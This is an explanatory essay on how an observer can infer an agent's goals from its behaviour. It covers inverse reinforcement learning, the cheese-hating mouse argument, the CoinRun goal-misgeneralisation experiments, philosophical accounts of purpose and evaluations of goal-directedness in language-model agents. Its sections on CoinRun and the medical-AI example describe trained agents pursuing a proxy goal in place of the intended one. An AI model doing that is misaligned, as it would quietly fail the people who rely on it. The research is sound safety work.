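Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a policy and tries to recover the rewards, which reverses the usual search for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Ng and Russell (2000) suggested in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* that this could help machines learn skills from demonstrations and help scientists find out what a natural system is optimising.

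A reward function here gives a number to each state the agent can be in. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from then on if it keeps to its policy, with later rewards counting for less. Ng and Russell showed that a policy is optimal for a reward function exactly when, in every state, the action it prescribes leads to states that are, on average, at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to.

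For example, the mouse might be in a corridor of three squares, where it can stay put or move one square at a time. It always runs to the right-hand end and stays there. Suppose only the last square carries a reward, of 1 per step, and each step of delay reduces a reward's worth by a tenth. The last square then has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, the middle square 9 and the first 8.1. Running right always leads to a more valuable square, so this reward function fits the behaviour, but so do others.

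| Rewards, from left to right | Values if the mouse runs right | Does running right fit? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0, 1 | 8.1, 9, 10 | Yes |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 8.55, 9.5, 10 | Yes |
| 1, 1, 1 | 10, 10, 10 | Yes, and so does any other behaviour |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | No, the mouse should stay on the first square |

The behaviour rules out the last reward function but does not show which of the others the system has. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons for this. One is that some reward functions differ only in how we write them down, since their zero point and unit are arbitrary, like those of a utility function. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and regard it as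 harmless.

They put constant rewards in the same category, although these are harder to rule out. An agent whose reward is constant is indifferent to every outcome and may do anything, including run to the right every time, so no experiment can prove that an agent is not indifferent. But if the mouse is indifferent, we have no reason to expect it to run right again tomorrow, so an observer who judges hypotheses by how well they predict can set aside the hypothesis of indifference.

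The other reason is that the experiment may have been uninformative. The mouse never had to show whether it likes the middle square more than the first, because it was always on its way to the last. If the experimenter blocks off the last square, the mouse has to choose between the other two. Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity experimental unidentifiability and show how to remove it.

### What an observer can learn by choosing the environments

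Their illustration is an agent in a grid that always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. Some of these paths pass through another square, *y*. The agent may care only about *x*, or it may also like *y* a little and pass through it when doing so doesn't lengthen the path. When the experimenter moves the walls, the agent's new route shows that it likes *y*. Another arrangement shows that it prefers *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4 steps away.

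Amin and Singh then prove that an experimenter who can build any environment can identify the whole reward function, apart from the harmless differences in how we write it down. In the first stage of their method, the agent chooses between pairs of states, and the preferred state from each pair advances, as in a knockout tournament. This finds the best state, and a similar tournament finds the worst. In the second stage, the agent chooses between staying in a given state and gambling between the best and worst states. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, the same method used to give plain water a utility of 0.6 in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory.

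The method needs few environments because each one can test many states at once. With 1,000 states, about ten rounds find the best state and another ten find the worst. Ten more determine every other state's reward to within a thousandth of the difference between the best and worst rewards.

But the proof makes strong assumptions. The agent must behave optimally in every environment, understand how each new one works and keep the same reward function throughout. The experimenter must see what the agent would do in every state, and be able to make any action lead anywhere. Amin and Singh call this last power unrealistic, so they also study an experimenter who can choose only from a limited set of environments, such as mazes with movable walls. Always picking the maze guaranteed to rule out the most remaining reward functions works nearly as well as possible. *A Behavioural and Representational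 Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* says that such experiments can identify a goal in principle, but that the assumptions are unlikely to hold for language-model agents.

The result also assumes a fixed list of states. If rewards could depend on everything the agent had done, the triviality objection would return.

### The mouse that hates cheese

Dropping the assumption that the agent behaves optimally causes a worse problem, because the same behaviour can then fit opposite goals. A mouse that runs to the cheese in every maze may love cheese and be perfect at getting what it wants, or hate cheese and be perfect at getting what it doesn't want. No maze would distinguish these two mice, because they would make the same turn at every junction.

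Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make this precise by dividing an agent into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The planner is whatever turns the reward function into a policy, including all the agent's biases and errors, so the policy is *p*(*R*). For any planner *p* there is an opposite planner, −*p*, which treats every reward as if it had the opposite sign. Then

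(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*)

so a perfect maximiser of a reward acts exactly like a perfect minimiser of its negative.

Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy, because we can always suppose that the planner ignores the reward function and produces the observed policy anyway. So a machine designed to serve people's preferences, with only their behaviour as evidence, could still serve them badly. Whatever it does, some reward function that fits their behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

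We cannot tell which mouse we have by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. The program for the mouse that hates cheese is hardly any longer than the program for the one that loves it, since we only have to add two minus signs.

Preferring simpler explanations may even favour absurd ones. Any account that reproduces a person's behaviour must contain enough information to specify that behaviour. It needs little else if it says that she wants nothing and simply behaves that way, or that all she wants at each moment is to do what she does. A realistic account has to include more, such as the size of each of her biases. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay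 for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

This second argument is less secure than the one about minus signs. Program lengths depend on the programming language, so the results hold only for languages that are "reasonable" in a certain sense. Armstrong and Mindermann also only conjecture that the realistic account is longer, though they support this with evidence about human judgement. But the argument about minus signs is enough to show that simplicity alone does not identify the intended goal.

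### Assumptions that restore an answer

People constantly work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which goals are likely. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could learn them from observation alone.

The simplest assumption is that the agent always does what is best by its own standards. This rules out the mouse that hates cheese and leaves only the ambiguities that Ng and Russell described. It is too strict for people and most animals, so many researchers assume instead that agents make random errors, and make worse ones less often. MacDermott and colleagues' measure relies on this kind of assumption. The assumption fails when the errors are systematic. If a man resolves every morning to go to bed early and stays up every night,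 a researcher who assumes his errors are random will conclude that he wants to stay up.

Researchers can allow for particular biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead or giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and infer these along with the preferences, but they then have to decide which biases to include. They could also assume that people's apparent errors were the best use of limited brainpower in the conditions in which humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's, which they clearly are not.

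A different kind of assumption concerns what goes on inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She calls with a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that Bob is unlikely to have that pair. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win a large sum, and have concluded from his confident play that he does have it. Calling makes sense for either goal, even though the two are opposites.

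If we could see that Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards, and calls when it is high, we would conclude that she wants the money. But we would have to know that the quantity she calculates represents her chance of winning. If Alice is human, it would be easier to watch her play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this would work only because we already assume a great deal about how people behave. That is true, but the assumption that Alice tends to further her aims is modest. An agent that reliably defeated its own aims would be very strange, and it is unclear what would make those its aims.

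### When the agent's model of the world is unknown

Amin and Singh assume that their agent understands every environment it enters. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, drop this assumption but still assume that the agent chooses what it judges best. Their agent acts on a model of what causes what. In the environment where it trained, the model correctly predicts the results of each decision. The observer knows these results and the agent's goal. Bellot and colleagues ask which decisions the observer can rule out when conditions change.

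In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. The patients are of five equally common types, which neither the AI nor the observer can see, and two of these types have a certain level of blood pressure. The AI then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which gives all of them that level. Two models fit the training results equally well but lead to opposite choices.

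| Patients who do well | Treatment A | Treatment B | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In training, on either model | 40% | 60% | B |
| With the second drug, on the first model | 20% | 80% | B |
| With the second drug, on the second model | 80% | 40% | A |

With the second drug, the models' predictions differ only for the three types of patient that never had this level of blood pressure in training. The training results don't show how those patients would respond. If the AI chose treatment A, it might still want patients to do well and be using the second model, but an observer who expected B might conclude that it no longer wanted this.

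Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision after a change of this kind. In the example, the observer adds the share of patients on treatment B who had this level of blood pressure and did well to the share of patients on treatment A who had it and did badly. If the sum is greater than 1, the AI must prefer B. Here it is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the observer cannot rule out A. Because only 40 per cent of the patients had this level of blood pressure, the sum could never have exceeded 0.8. The observer can predict what the AI will do under the new condition only if that condition was common in training.

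If the AI knows only that something has changed, and not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision, however much training behaviour they study. It helps to see the AI in several environments, to know something about the new patients, or to know more about how the variables affect one another. These are worst-case results, so they do not show that real agents are usually unpredictable. A doctor would probably have good reasons to find one of the two models more plausible.

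Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that pursues a stand-in for the patient's health, such as its own idea of how the disease is progressing. If the observer knows nothing about how the stand-in relates to health, the observer again cannot rule out any decision. If the stand-in indicates health in at least 90 per cent of the cases where the patient does well, the observer learns something. They calculate the lowest advantage that the AI could assign to B over A, on a scale where −1 means that the observer has learned nothing. It is −0.4 if the AI pursues health itself and −0.64 if it pursues the stand-in.

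### The agent that ran past the coin

A well-known experiment shows what can happen when pursuing a stand-in for a goal no longer achieves the goal. In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin.

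Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. The reward had been correct throughout. In the training levels, getting the coin and going to the right-hand end required the same behaviour, so nobody could have told from that behaviour which goal the agent had.

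Moving the coin ruled out one goal but left others possible. The agent might have been heading for the wall next to where the coin used to be, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time, which suggests it was trying to move right rather than reach the wall. But it always started on the left, so it might also have been trying to get as far as possible from its starting point. Starting it at the right-hand end of a level would distinguish these two goals.

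In another experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. This is the granularity problem in a trained network. The original target was both yellow and a line, so training did not show which property mattered.

It is less clear whether the CoinRun agent had a goal at all. "Keep going right and jump over whatever is in the way" is a simple rule, and Orseau and colleagues might well class a system that followed it as a device. Langosco and colleagues use the comparison between agents and devices in their definition of goal misgeneralisation, but they tested this definition only on artificial paths in a small grid. Paths to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, compared with 0.07 for a policy that moved at random unless it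 came across a memorised route. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in more complex environments.

Another of their maze experiments gives better evidence of a goal. The cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and when they moved the cheese, the agent still found its way to that corner. Since the mazes varied, a rule like "keep going right" would often have led it into a dead end.

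More varied training makes the problem less likely. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agent went for the coin much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and got the same basic result. It also found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level would collect them anywhere. The maze agent needed more variation, and continued to rely on the corner until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

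*CoinRun* (2023) reports success with a different method. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels. The agent then continued learning in levels where the coin was elsewhere, without receiving any information about rewards there, and learned to go for the coin. From the new levels, it could learn that the coin and the end of the level were different things, but not which of them its designers wanted. Its preference for the coin must therefore have depended on the learning method as well as on what it saw.

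These experiments show that an observer can watch an agent succeed in thousands of different levels and still be wrong about its goal, if the levels never vary in the way that would distinguish that goal from others. The experiments used small networks in simple games, so they do not show how often larger systems learn the wrong goal.

### How the five views interpret these results

On the cybernetic view, the agent's behaviour in the new levels shows that its goal was to go right, because it compensated for obstacles between it and the right-hand end but not for missing the coin. The view also implies that this was its goal in training, because the agent would have run past the coin then too if somebody had moved it.

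A defender of the choice view can say that only the new levels, not the training levels, offered the agent a choice between the coin and the end of the level. This view also gives a quick answer to Armstrong and Mindermann. If a preference is just a pattern of choice, a mouse that always takes the cheese prefers cheese, and no mouse can hate cheese but always choose it. But by the same reasoning, the man who never gets to bed early prefers staying up.

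The intentional stance assumes rationality, so it also rules out the mouse that hates cheese. But it allows for false beliefs, which makes goals harder to identify. If Bellot and colleagues' medical AI makes a surprising choice, the cause may be either an unexpected goal or an unexpected belief. Both goals predicted the CoinRun agent's behaviour equally well in training, but only "go right" continued to predict it afterwards.

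Someone who thinks that goals are causes inside a system would say that the agent already had a goal to find before anyone moved the coin. Langosco and colleagues examined the two parts of their network. The actor chooses the moves. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come, and training uses these estimates to improve the actor. In 950 images from the game, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates, but they were much higher at the end of a level. When the wall was permeable, the estimates were highest just before the agent reached it, yet the actor kept going. The two parts had apparently learned different stand-ins for the coin. Since the critic does not choose any moves, someone who holds the causal view should look for the agent's goal in the actor.

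On the selection account, however, running right is *for* getting coins, because it became the agent's habit by leading to coins, and an agent that runs past one has made a mistake. Like the amino acids that platelets respond to as a sign of injury, the right-hand end of the level was a reliable sign until conditions changed. But every successful run in training also reached the right-hand end, so one could argue that training selected the agent for doing that. Even a complete training record may not be enough to choose between these two descriptions, and choosing between them would not help predict where the agent will run next.

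## Does the answer depend on the observer?

Two people could study the CoinRun agent's whole training record and still disagree about whether its goal is to get coins or to go right. If no further fact about the agent could show which of them is correct, its goal seems to depend partly on who is describing it.

This dependence could come from at least four things.

- The observer's interests affect how precise a description needs to be. Someone who wants to trap a mouse only needs to know that it will come for cheese, while a neuroscientist may want to know whether it comes for the taste or to end its hunger.
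- Prior assumptions are what the observer thought before seeing any behaviour, such as how likely mice are to pursue goals at all.
- The models considered are the explanations that the observer has thought of and can compare.
- The boundary is the line that the observer draws between the system and its surroundings. A thermostat on its own keeps a room at 20 degrees. A thermostat together with the woman who sets it keeps her comfortable, and the room may reach 23 when she has a cold.

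### Which differences disappear with more evidence?

Prior assumptions matter most when there is little evidence, so two observers can see the same few actions and disagree about whether a mouse is probably an agent. In the simplest comparison of agents and devices, ten turns, nine of them towards the cheese, favoured "agent" by 39.7 to 1. An observer who began with a probability of 1 in 10 that the mouse was an agent ends up at about 0.82, while one who began at 1 in 100 ends up at about 0.29 (odds of 39.7 to 99).

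Suppose the mouse does equally well at the next ten junctions, and at the ten after that.

| Junctions seen | Probability of "agent", starting from 1 in 10 | Starting from 1 in 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.994 | 0.94 |
| 30 | 0.9999 | 0.998 |

After 30 junctions the observers practically agree, but only because the hypotheses predict different turns. Armstrong and Mindermann's mouse that hates cheese makes the same turns in every maze as the mouse that loves it, so an observer who starts out thinking the two equally likely will still think so after a million junctions.

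More data can make an observer more confident in a wrong model if the right one is not among those considered. Suppose a mouse always turns left, and the cheese is on the left half the time. The observer considers only two models, "turns towards the cheese nine times out of ten" and "turns at random". After ten junctions the evidence favours random turning by about 165 to 1, and after twenty by about 27,000 to 1. The observer grows more confident that the mouse is unpredictable, even though it is perfectly predictable. A colleague who suggested "always turns left" could correct this at once using the same data. A longer list of models, along with experiments in which they predict different things, removes this kind of dependence on the observer.

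An observer has to choose where to draw a system's boundary, because no amount of data determines it. But "the thermostat keeps the room at 20 degrees" and "the thermostat and its owner keep her comfortable" do not contradict each other, because they describe different systems. The trapper and the neuroscientist don't contradict each other either, because they want to know different things about the mouse, and each could check the other's answer.

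### Kant's rule for studying organisms

All four can vary from one observer to another. In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), the philosopher Immanuel Kant described a dependence on the observer that would be the same for every human being.

Kant thought that we have to judge organisms as if an intelligence had designed them, because people could never fully understand them through mechanical laws alone. He considered it absurd to hope for a Newton who would explain even a blade of grass in this way. He contrasted organisms with watches. The parts of a watch work together, but one wheel does not produce another, and a broken watch does not mend itself. A tree grows its own parts, and its leaves help to sustain the branches that bear them.

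Kant did not conclude that an intelligence had designed organisms. "Mechanical laws alone produce everything in nature" and "mechanical laws alone do not produce some things" contradict each other if they are claims about the world. They are compatible as advice to a researcher, who can look for mechanical explanations as far as possible and also ask what each part of an organism is for. Kant called principles used in this way regulative, meaning that they guide inquiry without describing what nature is like.

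On Kant's view, then, purposes depend on how human understanding works, and individual biologists can't choose them. The rule can also be useful without being a finding about nature. An anatomist who asks what an unfamiliar gland is for will try experiments she might not otherwise have thought of, and these may show that the gland does nothing.

Kant's reason for calling the rule necessary is now much weaker. He thought people could not conceive of any other way to make sense of organisms, and Darwin's theory later supplied one. This leaves open whether talk of purposes is useful enough to keep.

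### Fact, bias or useful device?

Okasha asks whether statements in modern biology that give an organism a goal describe objective facts, reflect a bias that makes us see human-like purposes everywhere, or serve as a heuristic, a way of thinking that is useful even if it isn't literally true. He gives different answers for three kinds of statement.

He is most sceptical about the broad category that Mayr and Nagel tried to define, which includes a tadpole turning into a frog, a salmon swimming home and a body regulating its temperature. We learn nothing about how one of these processes works from knowing how another does. Psychologists have also found that people tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none. He suggests that these processes may have nothing in common except that they remind us of somebody trying to do something. He thinks the category is objective only if the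 processes share an internal mechanism, and the best candidate is a representation of the end state that helps to bring that state about.

This argument may be too strict. The variety of goal-directed processes may show that they do not form a natural kind, a grouping that exists independently of how people classify things, but it does not show that observers invent the pattern in each case. A sundial and a quartz watch work in completely different ways, but it is still a fact that both tell the time. Lee and McShea used one formula to measure persistence in bacteria and in a man, without assuming that they shared a mechanism.

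Okasha's second kind of statement attributes a mental representation of a goal to an animal. He thinks some of these attributions are probably true, because much human behaviour comes from such representations and other animals share our ancestry and have similar nervous systems. Others are false. *Portia* spiders, for example, scan the ground before they hunt, then make long detours around obstacles, during which they lose sight of their prey. Experiments indicate that they follow a simple rule, choosing their direction at each moment by whether they can see horizontal lines. Someone who says that the spider is planning a route is therefore mistaken, even though its behaviour naturally looks like planning.

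The third kind appears in evolutionary explanations, as when a biologist says that worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. Okasha thinks that the bee has no such desire, but that this way of speaking is still valuable. It treats the whole animal as pursuing one goal, which works only if nearly all its traits evolved because they helped it to survive and reproduce, a condition he calls unity of purpose.

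An animal's behaviour can lack unity of purpose. When a parasite called the lancet liver fluke infects an ant, the ant climbs to the top of a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself there with its jaws. The fluke needs a sheep to eat the ant to complete its life cycle, and the climbing makes this more likely. By day the ant looks for food as usual. A biologist who treated the ant as a single agent pursuing its own survival would not understand why it climbs. So even if treating an animal as an agent is only a heuristic, whether it works for a particular animal depends on facts that biologists can investigate. In this case it also depends on where the biologist draws the agent's boundary, since the climbing makes sense once the fluke is counted as a separate agent.

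### Patterns that nobody has noticed

If talk of goals works for most ants and fails for infected ones, something about the ants must explain the difference. It could be a pattern in their behaviour. Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) argues that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than an item-by-item list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

One of his examples is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, played on a grid of cells that are either on or off. A simple rule about each cell's neighbours determines its state at the next step. A certain group of five "on" cells, called a glider, reappears every four steps one square further along a diagonal. Someone who knows this can say where a glider will be after 400 steps, if nothing is in its way, without calculating the state of any cell. Gliders are not part of the game's rule, but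 predicting the same thing without them takes far more calculation.

You can shorten a description of the mouse's behaviour in a similar way. Suppose the mouse makes 100 turns, and you want to report them to a colleague who already knows where the cheese was. Listing each turn as left or right takes 100 bits. If the mouse turned towards the cheese 90 times, you can instead say that it always did so except at ten junctions. Giving the number of exceptions takes about 7 bits and identifying the junctions takes about 44, so the report needs about 51 bits, plus a few to state the rule. If the mouse had turned at random and gone towards the cheese 50 times, the same method would take about 103 bits and would not shorten the report.

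The saving is objective in that anyone who calculates it gets the same result. But "it turned towards the cheese" and "it turned towards the smell" have the same ten exceptions and save the same 49 bits. Dennett's criterion therefore establishes that the turns follow a pattern, but not that the mouse has one goal rather than another. Nor does it establish that the mouse has any goal at all, since the marble in a bowl also follows a pattern that can be described briefly.

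A more varied record would narrow the possibilities, but Dennett did not think it would always leave only one interpretation. He thought two observers could find different patterns in one person's behaviour, each with its own exceptions, and there might be no deeper fact about which pattern gave the person's real beliefs. For example, suppose one observer says that a man goes to the gym for his health, and counts his evenings in the bar as lapses. Another says that he goes for the company, and counts the days when he trains alone as exceptions. Seeing whether he still trains when the gym is empty would help to decide between them, but Dennett's claim is about cases in which every such test has already been done.

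### When all the behaviour is known

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, examine this situation mathematically. They imagine a theorist who knows a system's whole policy, meaning how it would respond to any series of inputs over any number of trials. The theorist looks for a goal and a set of beliefs that would make this policy optimal. The goal is always that some event, called success, should happen at least once. The beliefs describe how the system's actions affect its surroundings and the chance of success, and they may be completely wrong.

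Suppose a lamp lights one arm of a simple maze, and a mouse always takes the lit arm. This policy is optimal for all of the following pairs.

| Goal | Belief |
| --- | --- |
| To get the cheese | The cheese is in the lit arm |
| To avoid the cheese | The cheese is in the dark arm |
| To avoid the cat | The cat is in the dark arm |
| Some unspecified success | Entering the dark arm even once ends all hope of success |

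An experimenter could let the mouse find cheese in the dark arm and see whether it changed its choice. The theorist already knows whether it would, because the policy includes the mouse's response to every such experience. This knowledge may rule out the first three pairs, but not the last. That pair can be extended to cover any policy that prescribes a definite action in each situation, by assuming the system believes that any other action would end all chance of success.

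*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that this construction makes any deterministic policy uniquely optimal. A policy that involves chance can't be uniquely optimal if every alternative is open to the system, because it amounts to a mixture of other policies. Its probability of success is the average of theirs, so at least one of them must do at least as well. Every deterministic system, including a rock, therefore follows the single best policy for achieving some goal.

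McGregor and colleagues regard the variety of permissible attributions as a strength of their approach, because Dennett thought of the intentional stance as optional. They say their result challenges methods, like that of Orseau and colleagues, that try to identify agents from behaviour. The challenge is weaker if the observer rejects descriptions that have to contain the whole policy, such as the last belief in the table and Shah's utility functions. McGregor and colleagues doubt that it would often be useful to explain a real agent with such a description, and acknowledge that their framework does not yet provide a way to judge which attributions are better than others.

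They also found that beliefs and goals are hard to separate even when an agent reasons perfectly. For example, a woman wants at least one copy of a letter to reach a friend. She sends the first by sea, with a 90 per cent chance that it will arrive, and will never learn whether it did. If it arrives, a second copy would get through only by sea. If a storm sinks the ship, a second copy would get through only by land. She should send the second copy by land, since this guarantees that one copy arrives, whereas sending both by sea gives only a 90 per cent chance. An observer who saw her choose the land route might conclude that she thought the sea route was closed, but she thinks it is probably open and chooses land because the second copy matters only if the first was lost.

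The answer also depends on what the observer assumes about a system's limits. A driver wants to take the second exit from a motorway, but the exits look identical and he can't remember whether he has passed one. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never does, he misses both. The best he can do is turn off with probability one half at each exit, which gives him a 1 in 4 chance of taking the right one. McGregor and colleagues use a version of this puzzle to show that random behaviour can be uniquely optimal for a system without memory. An observer who assumed that the driver had a good memory would think he didn't care where he was going. The list of models makes a difference here, but the driver's memory is a fact about him that somebody could test.

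### Reading beliefs from physical states

An observer who can look inside a system has more evidence, and can apply the consistency check that Biehl and Virgo propose in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the state of the world directly and has to infer it from signals. The observer assigns a belief to each internal state of the system. The check has two conditions. When a signal moves the system from one state to another, the new state's belief must be what Bayes' rule gives for the old belief and that signal. In every state, the system must also do what is best for the proposed goal, given its belief.

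Biehl and Virgo illustrate this with a device that stores a number between 0 and 1 and changes it after each signal. They read the number as the probability that some hidden condition, which can be either X or Y, is X. Suppose the device stores 0, so that it is certain of Y. According to the model of the world that they attribute to it, its next action makes X and Y equally likely. Signal 1 then arrives with probability 1/5 if the condition is X and 3/5 if it is Y. By Bayes' rule, the probability of X after signal 1 is

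(1/2 × 1/5) / (1/2 × 1/5 + 1/2 × 3/5) = 0.25

The device's own rule also changes the number from 0 to 0.25. If the rule had changed the number to 0.4, this interpretation would have failed. Although the observer proposed the interpretation, the device's physical workings determine whether it passes.

A device can pass the test even if its beliefs are false, because the hidden condition need not exist. This helps explain a mouse that searches an empty maze for cheese, but it also means that several interpretations can pass. Even a device with no effect on its surroundings could pass under the interpretation that it believes it is acting on them. The test is also too strict for real animals, because it requires the system to follow Bayes' rule exactly. A mouse that only roughly updated its expectations would fail.

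### Agency relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that an observer must always make such choices before asking whether a system is an agent. They define agency as the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and call the set of choices a reference frame. It has four parts: a boundary around the system, the causal variables used to decide whether the system is the source of its own actions, a principle for telling meaningful goals from meaningless ones, and a decision about which changes in behaviour count as adapting. For a thermostat, the choices might be as follows.

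| Part of the frame | A choice that favours agency | A choice that counts against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boundary | The thermostat and its designers | The thermostat alone |
| Causal variables | The temperature and the switch | Also the person who turns the dial |
| Meaningful goals | Any state that the system restores | Only goals that predict more than the wiring does |
| Adaptation | Any change in what it does | Only a change in the rule it follows |

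Where the observer draws the boundary can even change whether a policy is uniquely optimal for some pair of goal and set of beliefs. Suppose a program uses a random number generator to choose its moves. If the generator is part of the program, the program's policy involves chance, so by McGregor and colleagues' theorem it is not uniquely optimal for any such pair. The observer can instead treat the random numbers as signals from outside, without changing anything in the computer. The program then responds to each signal in a definite way, and its policy is uniquely optimal for at least one pair.

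Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof for later work. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their examples show only that more than one choice is possible. They mention that a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A frame that allows this goal is a poor one because it does not help anyone predict what the rock will do. Abel and colleagues suggest that researchers might select frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour, though they say it is unclear which selection principles are defensible. If some are, the choice is not entirely arbitrary.

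### Can a relative quantity be objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude, partly from Dennett's stance, that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that researchers who rely on the stance have to accept several interpretations of the same system, provided each predicts well in its own context. They add that anyone who probes for intentional behaviour will of course find it.

This last remark goes too far, because a researcher who looks for a goal with these methods can fail to find one. A mouse that chooses its turns at random has a maximum entropy goal-directedness of zero with respect to the cheese, and Orseau and colleagues' method classified a random path as produced by a device rather than an agent.

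The main argument shows that goal-directedness is relative, but relative quantities can be measured. If a passenger walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour in a train travelling at 100, her speed is 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the ground. An observer has to choose what to measure her speed against, but once they have chosen the train, her speed is 5, whatever they would like it to be.

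The same is true of the mouse. Suppose a researcher says that the system is the mouse, its options are left and right, the goal to test is getting the cheese, and the alternative is random choice. The mouse turns towards the cheese nine times out of ten, and the researcher reports a score of 0.53 bits per junction. Anyone can check the calculation. They can also watch another 100 turns, and if only 55 of them are towards the cheese, the new score is about 0.007 bits per junction. The first score would then have been a bad guide to the mouse's behaviour, even though the researcher calculated it correctly and nobody changed the frame.

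Rajcic and Søgaard could accept most of this. They say that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions prominently and use the measures only in suitable settings, so part of the disagreement is about the word "objective". They would prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour emerges when several agents interact in a realistic simulation, without first defining the agents' goals. But researchers must still decide what to include in the simulation and which behaviour counts as persistent, so this approach also needs a frame.

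Goal-directedness scores differ from speeds in that nobody has a general formula for converting them from one frame to another. We can work out the passenger's speed relative to the ground by adding the train's speed to her speed relative to the train. But if one laboratory counts an agent's notes to itself as part of the agent and another counts them as part of its surroundings, neither can work out the other's score from its own. They would have to agree on what counts as part of the agent and measure again.

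## What has been found in language-model agents

Researchers who study a language-model agent have to decide what kind of goal-directedness to look for before they measure anything. Many write a goal into the agent's instructions and measure how far its behaviour serves that goal. Others look for preferences that no instruction mentions. An agent could do badly on the first kind of test and still have strong preferences, or work hard at every task without caring about the outcome.

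### Not trying, or not able

A model that builds a poor tower out of blocks may lack the ability to build a better one, or it may not be using the ability it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, by Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, tries to separate the two. It defines goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and measures it as

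*GD* = (*A* − *R*) / (*F* − *R*)

where *A* is the model's average performance, *R* is the performance of random actions, and *F* is what the model would achieve if it made full use of its abilities. The formula has the same form as Lee and McShea's measure of persistence. The difference is that a score of 1 requires only the model's best, not perfection, so a clumsy model can still be fully goal-directed.

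The hard part is finding *F*. Everitt and colleagues chose tasks that they could break into parts, and tested each model on the parts separately. In one task, the model has three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and must build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure each block any number of times, but a single measurement has a typical error of a tenth of the block's height. For an 8-centimetre block, that is 0.8 centimetres, and averaging 16 measurements reduces it to about 0.2.

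The researchers first asked each model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights. If the simulated builder's towers average 17 centimetres, towers made from random pairs of blocks average 15, and the model's towers average 16.2, the model's score is (16.2 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.6.

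In the other three tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one version, it was given the heights and only had to propose an arrangement. In another, it also had to build the towers, with a 20 per cent chance that any action would be replaced by a random one and a 20 per cent chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The last version added the noisy measurements.

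Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities, even on tasks with five blocks or fewer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but they also seemed to fall somewhat short when they had to measure the blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then started building without taking more.

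The scores depended on more than success. No model was perfect at planning and building the two towers, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very high because they built as well in the full task as when they only had to build. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they were nearly perfect at building on its own but no better than the others at the full task.

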